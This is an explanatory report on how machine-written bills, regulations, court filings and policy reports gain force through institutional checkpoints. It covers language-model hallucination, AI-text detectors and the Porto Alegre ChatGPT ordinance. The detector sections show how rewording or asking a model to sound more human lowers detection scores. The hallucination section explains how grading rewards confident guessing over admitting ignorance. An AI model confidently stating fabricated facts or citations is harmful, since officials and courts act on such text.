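# Machine-written documents in legislatures, agencies and courts: how they gain force and where human review stops them

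## How does a document come to have force in an institution?

Legislatures, government agencies and courts act on written documents such as bills, regulations, briefs and reports. Some people now have these documents written by a language model, an AI system trained to continue text. In October 2023 the 36-member city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The following month its sponsor disclosed that ChatGPT, a language-model chatbot, had written the text, according to Jeantet and Savarese's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (2023).

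The ordinance bound the city because the council had voted for it, and a draft by the city's best lawyer would have gained the same force from that vote.

### Why institutions act on documents

Officials mostly decide about events they did not see, such as an accident or the sale of a house, so they work from documents. In his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott calls such records "the operative facts in a court of law". A person defending a claim to a house, for example, normally has to produce a deed. Scott concludes that an error in an official document can have more power, and keep it for longer, than a truth that nobody reported.

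In *Document Acts* (2014), the philosopher Barry Smith explains why paper took on this role. Unlike a spoken promise, a document lasts after it is made, so other people can inspect it, sign it, amend it and pass it on. Neighbours' memories may be enough to preserve a debt in a village, but strangers in a large society need something that outlasts memory. Smith cites the historian Michael Clanchy's example of thirteenth-century England, where "to record" stopped meaning to bear oral witness and came to mean to produce a document.

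In Smith's account, a contract creates an obligation, a licence creates a permission, and a divorce decree ends a marriage. Each has this effect only if the person who fills in the document has the authority to do so and acts with the appropriate intentions in the appropriate setting. Procedural rules set out these conditions and attach a consequence to a text that arrives in the right form from the right person. Officials therefore don't have to investigate everything afresh, but each relies on someone earlier in the chain to have checked.

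### Legal force, practical force and adoption

Legal force is the power of a document to bind people or oblige an official to act. Statutes, regulations and court orders have it. A US federal appeals court held in 1987 that a valid legislative rule binds everyone, including courts, to the same extent as a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

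A document has practical force when it shapes a decision without binding anyone. A memo to a minister, a consultant's report or a citizen's comment on a planned regulation can have this kind of force. If a health ministry closes a hospital because of a report, the closure order has the legal force, but the report may have determined the decision.

A document's appearance is a poor guide to what kind of force it has. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, compares the four forms of legislation that Congress uses. Bills and joint resolutions can become law. Simple and concurrent resolutions express views or deal with Congress's internal matters, and they never go to the President. The same sentence about trade policy could appear in a bill and in a concurrent resolution, but only the bill could make it law.

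Drafting a text means writing it, and adopting it means making it one's own through a vote, signature, filing or publication. Different people usually do the two jobs, and the drafter often has no authority. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue that the power to make law comes from norms of the legal system, which determine who holds the power, under what conditions they may use it and what follows when they do. They add that for a body with many members, even the "intention" behind a law amounts to the procedure the body followed, since an assembly has no single mind. Legal philosophers dispute whether a machine-written draft changes any of this.

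After a document is drafted, it goes through checkpoints, which are stages at which a person can read, correct or reject it before it takes effect. A document can pass a checkpoint without careful review, since a legislator may vote for a bill without reading it and a judge may skim a brief.

### A bill

In the US House of Representatives, anyone may draft a bill, including an aide or a lobbyist, but only a member may introduce it. That member, called the sponsor, and the sponsor's staff are the first checkpoint.

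The draft then usually goes to legislative counsel, the non-partisan lawyers who turn lawmakers' proposals into bill text. No House rule requires this step, though use of the office is nearly universal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*. Counsel ask whether a policy for "the States" also covers the territories, who will carry it out, and what happens to those who ignore it. They also watch for differences in wording that a layman would miss. In a definition, "means A, B and C" excludes everything else, while "includes A, B and C" allows D as well.

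The House Office of the Legislative Counsel describes its job as putting members' policy preferences into clear and legally effective language, so this checkpoint leaves the wisdom of the policy to the member. It also largely leaves to the member any "findings", the passages in which some bills assert facts. The office considers findings generally unnecessary and asks members who want them to send a draft, which its lawyers then help to edit. A bill's factual claims may therefore originate in the sponsor's office, where no one is required to have training in checking them.

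To introduce the bill, the sponsor signs it and places it in the "hopper", a box on the chamber floor. Cosponsors do not sign the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 edition of the same guide. The Speaker refers the bill to one or more committees, almost always on the advice of the House Parliamentarian. Committee members and their staff can hold hearings, rewrite the text or take no action, as happens with most bills. If the committee reports the bill and both chambers pass it, the President can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and a bill also becomes law if the President does nothing for ten days while Congress is in session.

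State and city legislatures use shorter versions of this process. In the Montana Legislature (2025), staff make sure a draft has the proper format, style and legal form. The sponsor then introduces it by signing the final draft and handing it to the clerk of the House or the secretary of the Senate.

### A US federal regulation

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, whose rules have the force of law. Agency staff write the draft and their superiors approve it. If the rule is "significant", it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA's reviewers check that the rule fits the President's policies and circulate it to other agencies. The agency must add a cost-benefit analysis for rules with large economic effects, and OIRA examines that too.

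The next procedure is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes it the default. The agency prints the proposal and the legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, tells the public that agencies must consider all "relevant matter presented" and address it when they publish the final rule. A comment therefore has practical force and, at least in principle, is sure to be read, though the agency may disagree with it.

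After the comment period, agency staff revise the text, and the agency approves it a second time. OIRA also reviews a significant rule twice, before the proposal and before the final version, according to the ten-step outline in *Federal Rulemaking Process* from ATF, the US firearms agency. The agency issuing the rule then publishes the final version with a statement of its basis and purpose and responses to the comments. In most cases, the rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

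After a rule is published, Congress can still overturn it by joint resolution. A court can also strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure, but only when someone the rule affects brings a case.

An agency may skip notice and comment when the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It also does not have to use the process for guidance documents, which set out its policy or how it reads the law. Guidance is not binding as a legislative rule is, but a company that wants to avoid trouble will probably follow it.

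### A court filing

A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, followed by motions and briefs. The first check on each of these papers is the person who signs it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. The signer is usually a lawyer, but people who represent themselves ("pro se" litigants) sign under the same rule. Good faith alone does not satisfy the rule. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court applied an objective standard of reasonable inquiry even to clients who sign papers their lawyers prepared.

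The clerk's office receives the filing but does little to check it. The federal rules in the *2010 US Code* (2010) forbid the clerk to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. A local rule in Ohio, Hamilton County Courts' *Rule XIX Accuracy and Procedure* (2025), makes the filer solely responsible for accurate captions and proper procedure, and relieves the clerk of any duty to verify them beforehand.

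A filing can have effects before any official has judged its contents. Once a plaintiff serves a complaint, the defendant must respond. Under the 1938 summons form in U.S. Reports' *Appendix of Forms*, a defendant who failed to answer in time faced judgment by default, and still does today.

Of all the readers on the four paths, the opponent has the strongest motive to find faults in a document, since a client is paying for them to be found. This protection weakens when the other side has no lawyer and disappears when it never turns up. The judge then decides, usually with help from law clerks. Judges sometimes ask the winning side to draft the order, and a judge who signs it adopts that side's words and gives them legal force. If the loser appeals, an appeals court can correct the result, but it looks mainly at the errors that the parties raise.

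### A policy report

No general statute sets out the steps that reports and memos must go through before ministers, agency heads and legislators rely on them. Typically an office commissions a report from its own staff, a consultancy or a university. The author is the first checkpoint, and the second is the official in the commissioning office who reads the draft and accepts or returns it. The office may have hired outsiders because nobody there, including that official, knew the subject. The decision-maker is the last checkpoint and may read only the summary.

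Herbert Simon, the theorist of organisations, called the way people choose under such conditions "satisficing", which means settling for what is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) counts it among his paradigm-changing contributions. A minister with a decision due on Friday wants a report that is good enough to act on, and judging whether it is good enough rarely involves checking its footnotes. No opponent has a right to reply before the decision, and no judge can strike a memo down for being wrong. Outsiders can find the mistakes only if the office publishes the report, and by then the minister may have acted on it.

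### How a language model writes, and why it hallucinates

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on an enormous body of text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the document is complete. Training begins with pretraining, which fits the model to the patterns of existing text. Then, in post-training, developers adjust it to give answers that people or automated graders score highly. Many products can also search the web or a legal database and use what they find.

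Nothing in the basic process compares a sentence with the world. A hallucination is false content that a language model states as fact, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of where it comes from. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.) They begin with a task that looks easier than writing: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can serve as such a sorter, if one counts as valid each statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write badly, and the paper puts a number on how badly:

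error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (valid statements ÷ invalid statements) − δ

Here δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves it small. If a model is asked for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, one date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information, the model spreads its probability evenly and cannot sort the right date from the wrong ones, so its sorting error is one half. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent, as expected from a blind guess among 365 days. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern behind them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

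A model could avoid all this by answering "I don't know", but post-training often discourages that answer. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Human judges also discourage it, because they often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

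It is unclear how far developers can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, but also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible, because a model that hallucinates on some inputs could still have a very low error rate on those that a law office or a ministry actually uses, especially if it is allowed to search for the answer or decline to give one.

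The kind of mistake matters as much as the rate. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that they can learn. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search, each gave a title that sounded right for the field and a year, and all three got both wrong. Legal citations also combine a regular form (two party names, a volume, a reporter, a page) with arbitrary facts, such as the page on which a case begins. A model without access to the sources can therefore be expected to get the form right more often than the facts. The result is a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, statute or study that does not exist, or a quotation that its source does not contain.

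A well-made bill or brief used to be a fair sign, though not proof, that a competent person had been over the text. The writer had usually spent years learning the form, and might notice mistakes during the hours spent on the wording. A language model can produce the same form in seconds, whether or not anyone reads the result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may even make readers less careful. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, do not solve this problem. They wrongly mark some share of human-written texts as machine-written, known as the false positive rate. Even a correct result shows only where the words came from, and a lawyer may have checked every line of a machine's draft, while a clerk may have typed an invented case by hand.

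## How much official text is machine-written, and how can anyone tell?

Officials rarely disclose that a language model wrote a document, so researchers estimate how often this happens. Some run AI-text detectors on published documents, while others survey the people who write them. A detector flagged between 2 and 15 per cent of the most recent documents from the UK and Swedish parliaments, depending on the country and on whether it was run on whole texts or single paragraphs.

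### How a detector works

Language models use some words and phrases more often than human writers do. In UK parliamentary texts, people tend to write "UK" where models tend to write "United Kingdom", according to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026). Plenty of people write "United Kingdom" too, so a detector has to combine many such differences.

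Many detectors do this with a large neural network, whose reasons for a verdict are hard to inspect. Suvanto and colleagues chose a simpler tool, a linear classifier, because a person accused of using AI should be able to see why. The classifier has a weight for each word and for each pair of neighbouring words, and it adds up the weights of those that occur in the text:

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wᵥfᵥ

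Each f is how often a word or word pair occurs, each w is its weight, and α is a constant. The classifier labels the text machine-written if the sum s is zero or more, and human-written otherwise.

The weights come from training texts whose origin the researchers know. Each one starts at

w = (c₁ − c₀) ÷ (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ counts how often the word occurs in the machine-written training texts and c₀ how often it occurs in the human ones. A word found only in machine-written texts starts at +1, and a word found only in human texts starts at −1. The software then classifies the training texts and corrects itself. When it wrongly labels a human text as machine-written, it lowers the weights of the words in that text, and after the opposite mistake it raises them.

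Suppose, as an invented example, that "robust" occurs 90 times in the machine-written texts and 10 times in the human ones, which gives it a weight of 0.8. "There" occurs 30 times and 70 times, for a weight of −0.4. The pair "robust support" has a weight of 0.3, and the constant and the sentence's other features are zero. "There is robust support" then scores −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the classifier labels it machine-written. If the writer changes "robust" to "strong", which has a weight of −0.1, the score falls to −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5 and the label changes to human-written.

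One word could reverse that verdict because the sentence has only four. Suvanto and colleagues made similar changes to a 42-word machine-written passage, which originally scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8. Replacing six more expressions lowered it to 2.94, which still counts as machine-written. The score fell slightly below zero only when they asked Gemini, Google's language model, to make the passage sound more human, and Gemini's version was much shorter.

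### Why researchers test detectors on old texts

Outsiders usually can't find out how a minister's office wrote a statement in 2026, so they can't check a detector's verdict on it. But they can test the detector on parliamentary documents from 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and using a language model before then took some technical skill, so these documents are very unlikely to be machine-written. If a detector flags one, it has almost certainly made a mistake, so the share it flags is a good estimate of its false positive rate for that kind of writing.

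Even a low false positive rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 statements contain machine-written passages and a detector flags all 20. With a false positive rate of 2.35 per cent, it will also flag about 23 of the 980 human-written statements, so more than half of the statements it flags will be human-written.

The same detector can still measure a trend. If it flagged 2.35 per cent of statements in 2021 and flags 15 per cent now, the statements have changed, even if nobody can tell which of the flagged ones a machine wrote. But the increase doesn't have to come from machine writing, because human writing also changes as new topics come up, and people who read a lot of chatbot text may pick up its phrases.

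### UK ministers' statements and Swedish motions

Suvanto and colleagues studied written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament. Ministers use the statements to announce decisions and report on their work, and members use the motions to propose measures. Neither makes law by itself.

They trained their detector using 1,400 English and 1,400 Swedish texts from before mid-2021. They had a Gemini model summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary. For half of the English texts, they used versions written by GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. They worked from summaries because a politician who uses a chatbot would probably start with a few key points. On paragraphs not used in training, the detector was right 95.0 per cent of the time in English and 97.2 per cent in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human-written paragraphs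 in English and 4.3 per cent in Swedish.

They then ran the detector on 4,209 UK statements from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish motions from autumn 2021 to April 2026. One test classified each text as a whole, and a second classified each paragraph separately and flagged a text if at least one paragraph looked machine-written. To reduce mistakes in the second test, they ignored short paragraphs and those with scores close to zero.

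| UK year | Whole text flagged (%) | At least one paragraph flagged (%) | Swedish session | Whole text flagged (%) | At least one paragraph flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13 | 2.35 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13 | 3.51 | 2021–22 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 0.13 | 4.44 | 2022–23 | 0.11 | 1.66 |
| 2024 | 0.29 | 6.09 | 2023–24 | 1.85 | 4.06 |
| 2025 | 0.23 | 8.09 | 2024–25 | 4.73 | 7.99 |
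| 2026 (to April) | 2.12 | 15.45 | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47 | 9.43 |

The Swedish whole-text results are the most convincing. In the 2021–22 session, the detector wrongly flagged only one motion. The sample averages about 2,700 motions a session, so the 6.5 per cent for 2025–26 probably represents well over a hundred motions.

The UK whole-text results come from far fewer documents. Ministers made about 800 statements a year, so the rates up to 2025 represent one, two or perhaps three statements a year. The 2.1 per cent for early 2026 probably represents about half a dozen. That is many more than the 2021 error rate would produce in four months, so the increase is probably real. However, a few more or fewer statements would change the percentage a lot.

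The paragraph test finds more, but it also makes more mistakes. The UK rate rose from 2.35 to 3.51 per cent between 2021 and 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. This may be chance, or ministers' writing may have changed for some other reason. A standard correction removes the expected false positives:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

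If the false positive rate has stayed at its 2021 level and the detector flags every statement with a machine-written paragraph, the true UK share for 2026 is about 13.4 per cent. If it misses one such statement in five, the share is about 16.9 per cent.

The table may exaggerate how fast use has grown. The detector was trained only on text from recent models, so it may miss text from the chatbots of 2023. Part of the measured rise could then come from politicians switching to newer models. Suvanto and colleagues acknowledge that using models from each year might have given slightly different results. They also warn against ranking the two parliaments, because machine-written text may be easier to detect in one language than in the other.

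### Disclosure

None of these documents disclosed any use of AI. Suvanto and colleagues searched all of them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and read every text that contained one.

Guidelines published in 2024 by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of national parliaments, tell parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". A UK government framework likewise recommends that government employees label AI-generated content where possible. Neither document is binding, but Suvanto and colleagues call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation". They also find some of the guidance too vague to follow. For example, the Union wants parliaments to make clear when AI output is "probabilistic rather than factual", although a language model produces all its text, true or false, from probabilities.

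Some politicians disclose their use of AI without being required to. In February 2026 Sean Willcott, a Kansas state representative, told a committee that he had used AI to help write some of his remarks, according to KXCV's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). The committee was discussing AI at the time, which probably made it easier to mention.

### US and Chinese government documents

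Agencies and ministries publish much more than parliaments do. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) covers 3,068 documents collected from four US and six Chinese sources. It compares documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021.

The detector was Pangram, a commercial product that divides a document into passages, classifies each one and reports what fraction of the text looks machine-written. A score of 0.13 for a source means that Pangram flagged, on average, 13 per cent of the text in each of that source's documents. The score could be the same whether a machine wrote about one document in eight from start to finish or a short passage in every document.

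All ten sources scored close to zero in 2021. By 2026 four had scores that chance was unlikely to explain:

- commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (0.14)
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet (0.13)
- work briefings from China's Ministry of Science and Technology (0.11)
- *Military Review*, a US Army journal (0.10)

News from DARPA, the US military's research agency, scored 0.08, but with only 13 documents from 2026, the true figure could be zero. AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, scored 0.01, which was not significant. Releases from the White House science office showed no signal either, though there were only five in 2026.

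Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that machine writing appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. Their figures support this only weakly, because the Chinese regulator's score covers eleven sections of its website, which carry news and commentary as well as binding rules. One document that Pangram rated entirely machine-written is a commentary praising a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors. The formal instruments of China's State Council, its central government, scored 0.01. In both countries, Pangram found little machine writing in the sources where documents with legal force are most common, and more in essays, news and commentary.

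Even when the average share of machine-written text is low, individual documents can have a much higher share. In April 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a Federal Register notice reorganising part of the Secretary's office, and Pangram flagged about half of the notice's text as machine-written.

The company behind Pangram partly funded the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rate Pangram as the best commercial detector, but they say few outsiders have tested it on Chinese. The low scores for 2021 suggest it rarely flags human-written Chinese by mistake, but those scores can't show how much machine-written Chinese it misses.

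Court papers show a similar rise. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy, who also used Pangram, report that the share of sampled US federal complaints with signs of machine writing rose from almost nothing to more than 18 per cent in 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used a method based on vocabulary and sentence length instead, and found an increase among self-represented litigants.

### What a detector cannot show

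A detector responds to a text's wording, which may not show who decided its content. One minister might decide every point of a statement and ask a chatbot only to phrase it. Another might ask the chatbot what the policy should be and write up the answer in her own words. A detector is more likely to flag the first statement, although the chatbot had far more influence on the second.

It also can't tell a draft that someone has checked from one that nobody read.

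Text written with light AI help is hard to classify. Suvanto and colleagues sort every text into human-written or machine-written, though they expect many real documents to mix the two. A member who writes in a second language may ask a chatbot to correct her grammar, and the detector might then flag a speech whose ideas and structure are all her own. Some research also suggests that detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often than others, even when they have used no AI.

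People can also disguise machine-written text, sometimes without meaning to. In tests on Russian texts, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that expanding a text changed 45.1 per cent of detection decisions on average, while replacing its dashes changed none. An aide who pads out a chatbot's draft to reach the usual length could therefore change the detection result. Most readers who judge a text without software are only slightly more accurate than if they guessed.

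Developers could make detection easier with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their model's word choices. Software built to detect the pattern can then check a text for it. A watermark works only if the developer builds it in, so a politician who wants to avoid detection can use a model without one.

### What officials report in surveys

Surveys can cover uses of AI that leave no trace in the text, but the results depend on who answers and how honestly.

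A 2023 survey of legislative technology offices by the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association that serves US state legislators and their staff, listed summaries and informational mailers among the ways legislators and their staff used AI. In 2024, 20 per cent of the legislative staff who answered the association's questions said they used generative AI in their work. In 2025, 44 per cent said so, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025), which reported a talk by the association's Will Clark. In both 2024 and 2025, 16 respondents said their office had an AI policy.

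These percentages represent very few people. The 2024 survey had 79 responses from 40 states. For 2025, McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter for state legislatures, that 23.5 per cent had a policy. If that is 16 respondents, about 68 people answered, and the number using AI rose from about 16 to about 30. Clark thinks actual use is higher, because the survey counts only those "willing to admit" to it. But staff interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

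Some offices have AI policies, which range from a ban to free use with caution, and some of these require a manager's consent. April 2026 guidance from Idaho's Legislative Services Office allows staff to draft and summarise with AI. Staff must check every figure and statement before it goes into the office's work, and the worked example in the guidance ends with them leaving ChatGPT and finishing by hand.

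In a much larger survey, the consultancy Penta Group asked 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff what shapes their opinions. Twenty-seven per cent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). That puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. A detector would miss this influence if a policymaker wrote a memo herself.

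Other surveys have smaller samples or less direct questions. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a March 2026 poll used AI in their legislative work, but more than two-thirds of the legislature did not answer. In another survey, 82 per cent of state chief information officers said their employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent in 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. The share of employees who used it could be much lower. Among lawyers in Texas, AI use rose from 30 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), and legal research was the most common use.

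These surveys count people, so they can't show what share of documents a machine wrote. An aide who has a chatbot summarise one article a week and an aide who has it write every memo both count as users.

The prompts that officials type into a chatbot would be better evidence, because they show what the person asked for and what the model added. The Washington State Legislature is redrafting its AI policy, and McNally says a key question is whether state law makes staff prompts public records. If it does, a journalist could request the prompts behind a bill and see which parts the staff had asked for.

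## What happened when bills, ordinances and regulations were drafted with chatbots?

Porto Alegre's law on stolen water meters is one of the few laws drafted with a chatbot whose prompt is public. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who sponsored it, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt in June 2023. An unsigned document on the website of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, reproduces the prompt, ChatGPT's draft and the council staff's revision, so readers can see which parts of the law came from Rosário, ChatGPT or the staff.

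### What ChatGPT added to the Porto Alegre law

Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal law, originating with the council and not the executive, that would stop the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. The chatbot, then running on GPT-3.5, took about 15 seconds to produce eight articles and a justification for the bill. Rosário's team of six would normally have needed several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. He had also asked the water department for help and got no reply.

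His prompt contained one rule. ChatGPT's draft contained several more, and most of them became law:

| Provision | In the prompt? | ChatGPT's draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for replacing a stolen meter | Yes | Protects the property owner | Protects the user of the service |
| Duty to report the theft | No | Owner must report it immediately | User must report it immediately |
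| Deadline for a new meter | No | 30 days after the report | 30 days after the report |
| Missed deadline | No | No water bills while the meter is missing | No water charges for the unmetered period |
| Negligence | No | Department may charge for the meter if the owner's negligence is proven | Department may charge only if the user's negligence is proven |
| Supplementary rules | No | Department may issue them | Deleted |

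Rosário had never thought of waiving the water bills, but he kept the idea "even though it wasn't mine", he said in an interview quoted in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*. He also did not know where the 30 days came from.

He wanted a ban on charging, but under the enacted text, *Lei Complementar nº 993* (Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), the department can still charge people who negligently failed to take "adequate" security measures. The law does not define "adequate", and the council's staff had deleted the article that would have let the department issue supplementary rules. Someone whose meter stood in an unfenced front yard might therefore still have to pay.

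Rosário said in his defence that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with the laws it has learned from the internet. But a councillor who copies a neighbouring city's law can ask that city whether a 30-day deadline is realistic. ChatGPT gave no source for its deadline, so councillors could not check it this way.

### What each checkpoint tested

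The council's drafting section, which reviews the form of members' proposals, received the bill on 7 June 2023. The justification broke off mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached its length limit, and Rosário hadn't noticed. The drafting section told his office, which sent a shorter justification, also written by ChatGPT, on 21 June.

Two days later the drafting section returned a revised bill. Its staff had turned a free-standing law into an amendment to the city's 1987 law on water and sewage services, and reduced eight articles to two. They had also replaced "owner" with "user of the service", which probably extends the protection to tenants who pay the water bill. Rosário told Jeantet and Savarese that he had presented the proposal without changing it, which may be true of the version he submitted. The Wall Street Journal reported that the council voted on the text exactly as ChatGPT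 had written it, but the drafting section had changed the wording and little of the substance.

The staff did not change the justification. It contained no figures on how many meters thieves took or what replacing them would cost. It also presented the meters' security as the water department's responsibility, and that passage went into the bill's official statement of reasons, the *Exposição de Motivos* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023).

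The council's legal office gave a different account in July. In *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), a non-binding opinion, it said that responsibility normally falls on the user, who has a duty to look after the equipment, and cited three court decisions from 2019 to 2021. It concluded that the bill was lawful because a law could shift the responsibility to the city. A councillor who read only the justification would not have learned that the bill reversed the usual position, though ChatGPT's statement might be read as a view of who ought to be responsible. The office did not comment on the discrepancy because its task was to examine the bill's legality. It left the merits to the councillors.

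The Constitution and Justice Committee also considered only legal and procedural questions. It asked whether water supply was a municipal matter and whether a councillor could introduce such a bill, because only the mayor may propose some measures, such as creating public jobs. According to *Parecer CCJ* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), the committee found no legal obstacle and approved its opinion by seven votes to none on 22 August, with Rosário, its vice-president, voting in favour.

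People made small errors in these papers too. The legal office cited article 225 of the city's basic law for the rule that water is a municipal service, while the committee cited article 255, probably because one of them mistyped a digit.

Several committees examined the bill, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*. The full council then passed it unanimously in October. Rosário and four other councillors signed the final text, *Redação Final* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), that month. It matches the drafting section's June version word for word. Mayor Sebastião Melo, whose water department would bear the cost, signed the bill on 23 November, and it took effect the same day.

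Reviewers at the early checkpoints caught a broken sentence and put the bill into the proper legal form. It was up to the councillors and the mayor to judge whether 30 days was workable and whether the negligence clause was fair, and none of them changed the text.

The case is good evidence of ordinary scrutiny because the reviewers didn't know that a chatbot had written the bill. It is weaker evidence about harder subjects, because Rosário deliberately chose a dull topic, expecting the bill to pass easily, and few councillors would want to vote against people whose water meters had just been stolen.

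### The reaction in Porto Alegre

Six days after the law took effect, Rosário announced on social media what he had done. He had deliberately kept it secret. He told the Associated Press that if he had revealed it earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, learned of it from the announcement. He called it a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws might be drafted the same way, though he conceded that no rule forbade it. Soon afterwards he told the Associated Press, "I changed my mind". He had read more and concluded that machine drafting was going to be a trend.

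Rosário himself said other councillors felt duped. João Bosco Vaz, of the Democratic Labour Party, said Rosário should have talked to his colleagues first, and called for the law's repeal. Sossmeier and Vaz objected to the secrecy and the precedent, but neither pointed to a fault in the law.

### Lawmakers who disclosed it

Two American lawmakers had used ChatGPT openly earlier in 2023. One of them, Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, had it generate a nonbinding resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI. He called this the first piece of federal legislation ever written by AI, as McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*.

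Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models such as ChatGPT. It got his office "70 percent of what we needed", he said, and people did the rest. The state legislature had not voted on the bill by the end of November 2023. Finegold supported writing bills with ChatGPT as long as the sponsor disclosed it, and wanted a watermark on text it generated. He also praised it for finding and citing existing laws quickly and correctly.

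Both texts were about AI, so drafting them with a chatbot helped make the lawmakers' point and gave them a reason to publicise it. Sponsors of bills about subjects such as farm subsidies or water meters don't have that reason to disclose how they were drafted.

### Machine-written drafts in the US House

In Congress, the lawyers of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel do the same work as Porto Alegre's drafting section, but much more of it. On 17 August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were drafting legislation with ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and that the results were straining the office. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting also said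 that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. The choice determines who benefits and by how much. A $1,000 credit reduces a tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction reduces taxable income by that amount, which saves $220 for someone who pays tax at 22 per cent. An exclusion leaves certain income out of taxable income. Unlike an ordinary credit, a grant also helps people who owe no tax.

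Another error concerns the definition of "state". If a bill defines the term as only the 50 states, it can exclude tribal nations and Washington DC from a federal programme. Counsel routinely ask sponsors what such terms should cover, but when a definition looks finished, they may assume that someone in the sponsor's office has already decided.

Machine-written drafts also contain wrong references to existing statutes. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called these "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". Many bills consist largely of instructions to insert or delete words in a numbered section of an earlier law. If the number is wrong, the change may apply to the wrong provision or be impossible to carry out.

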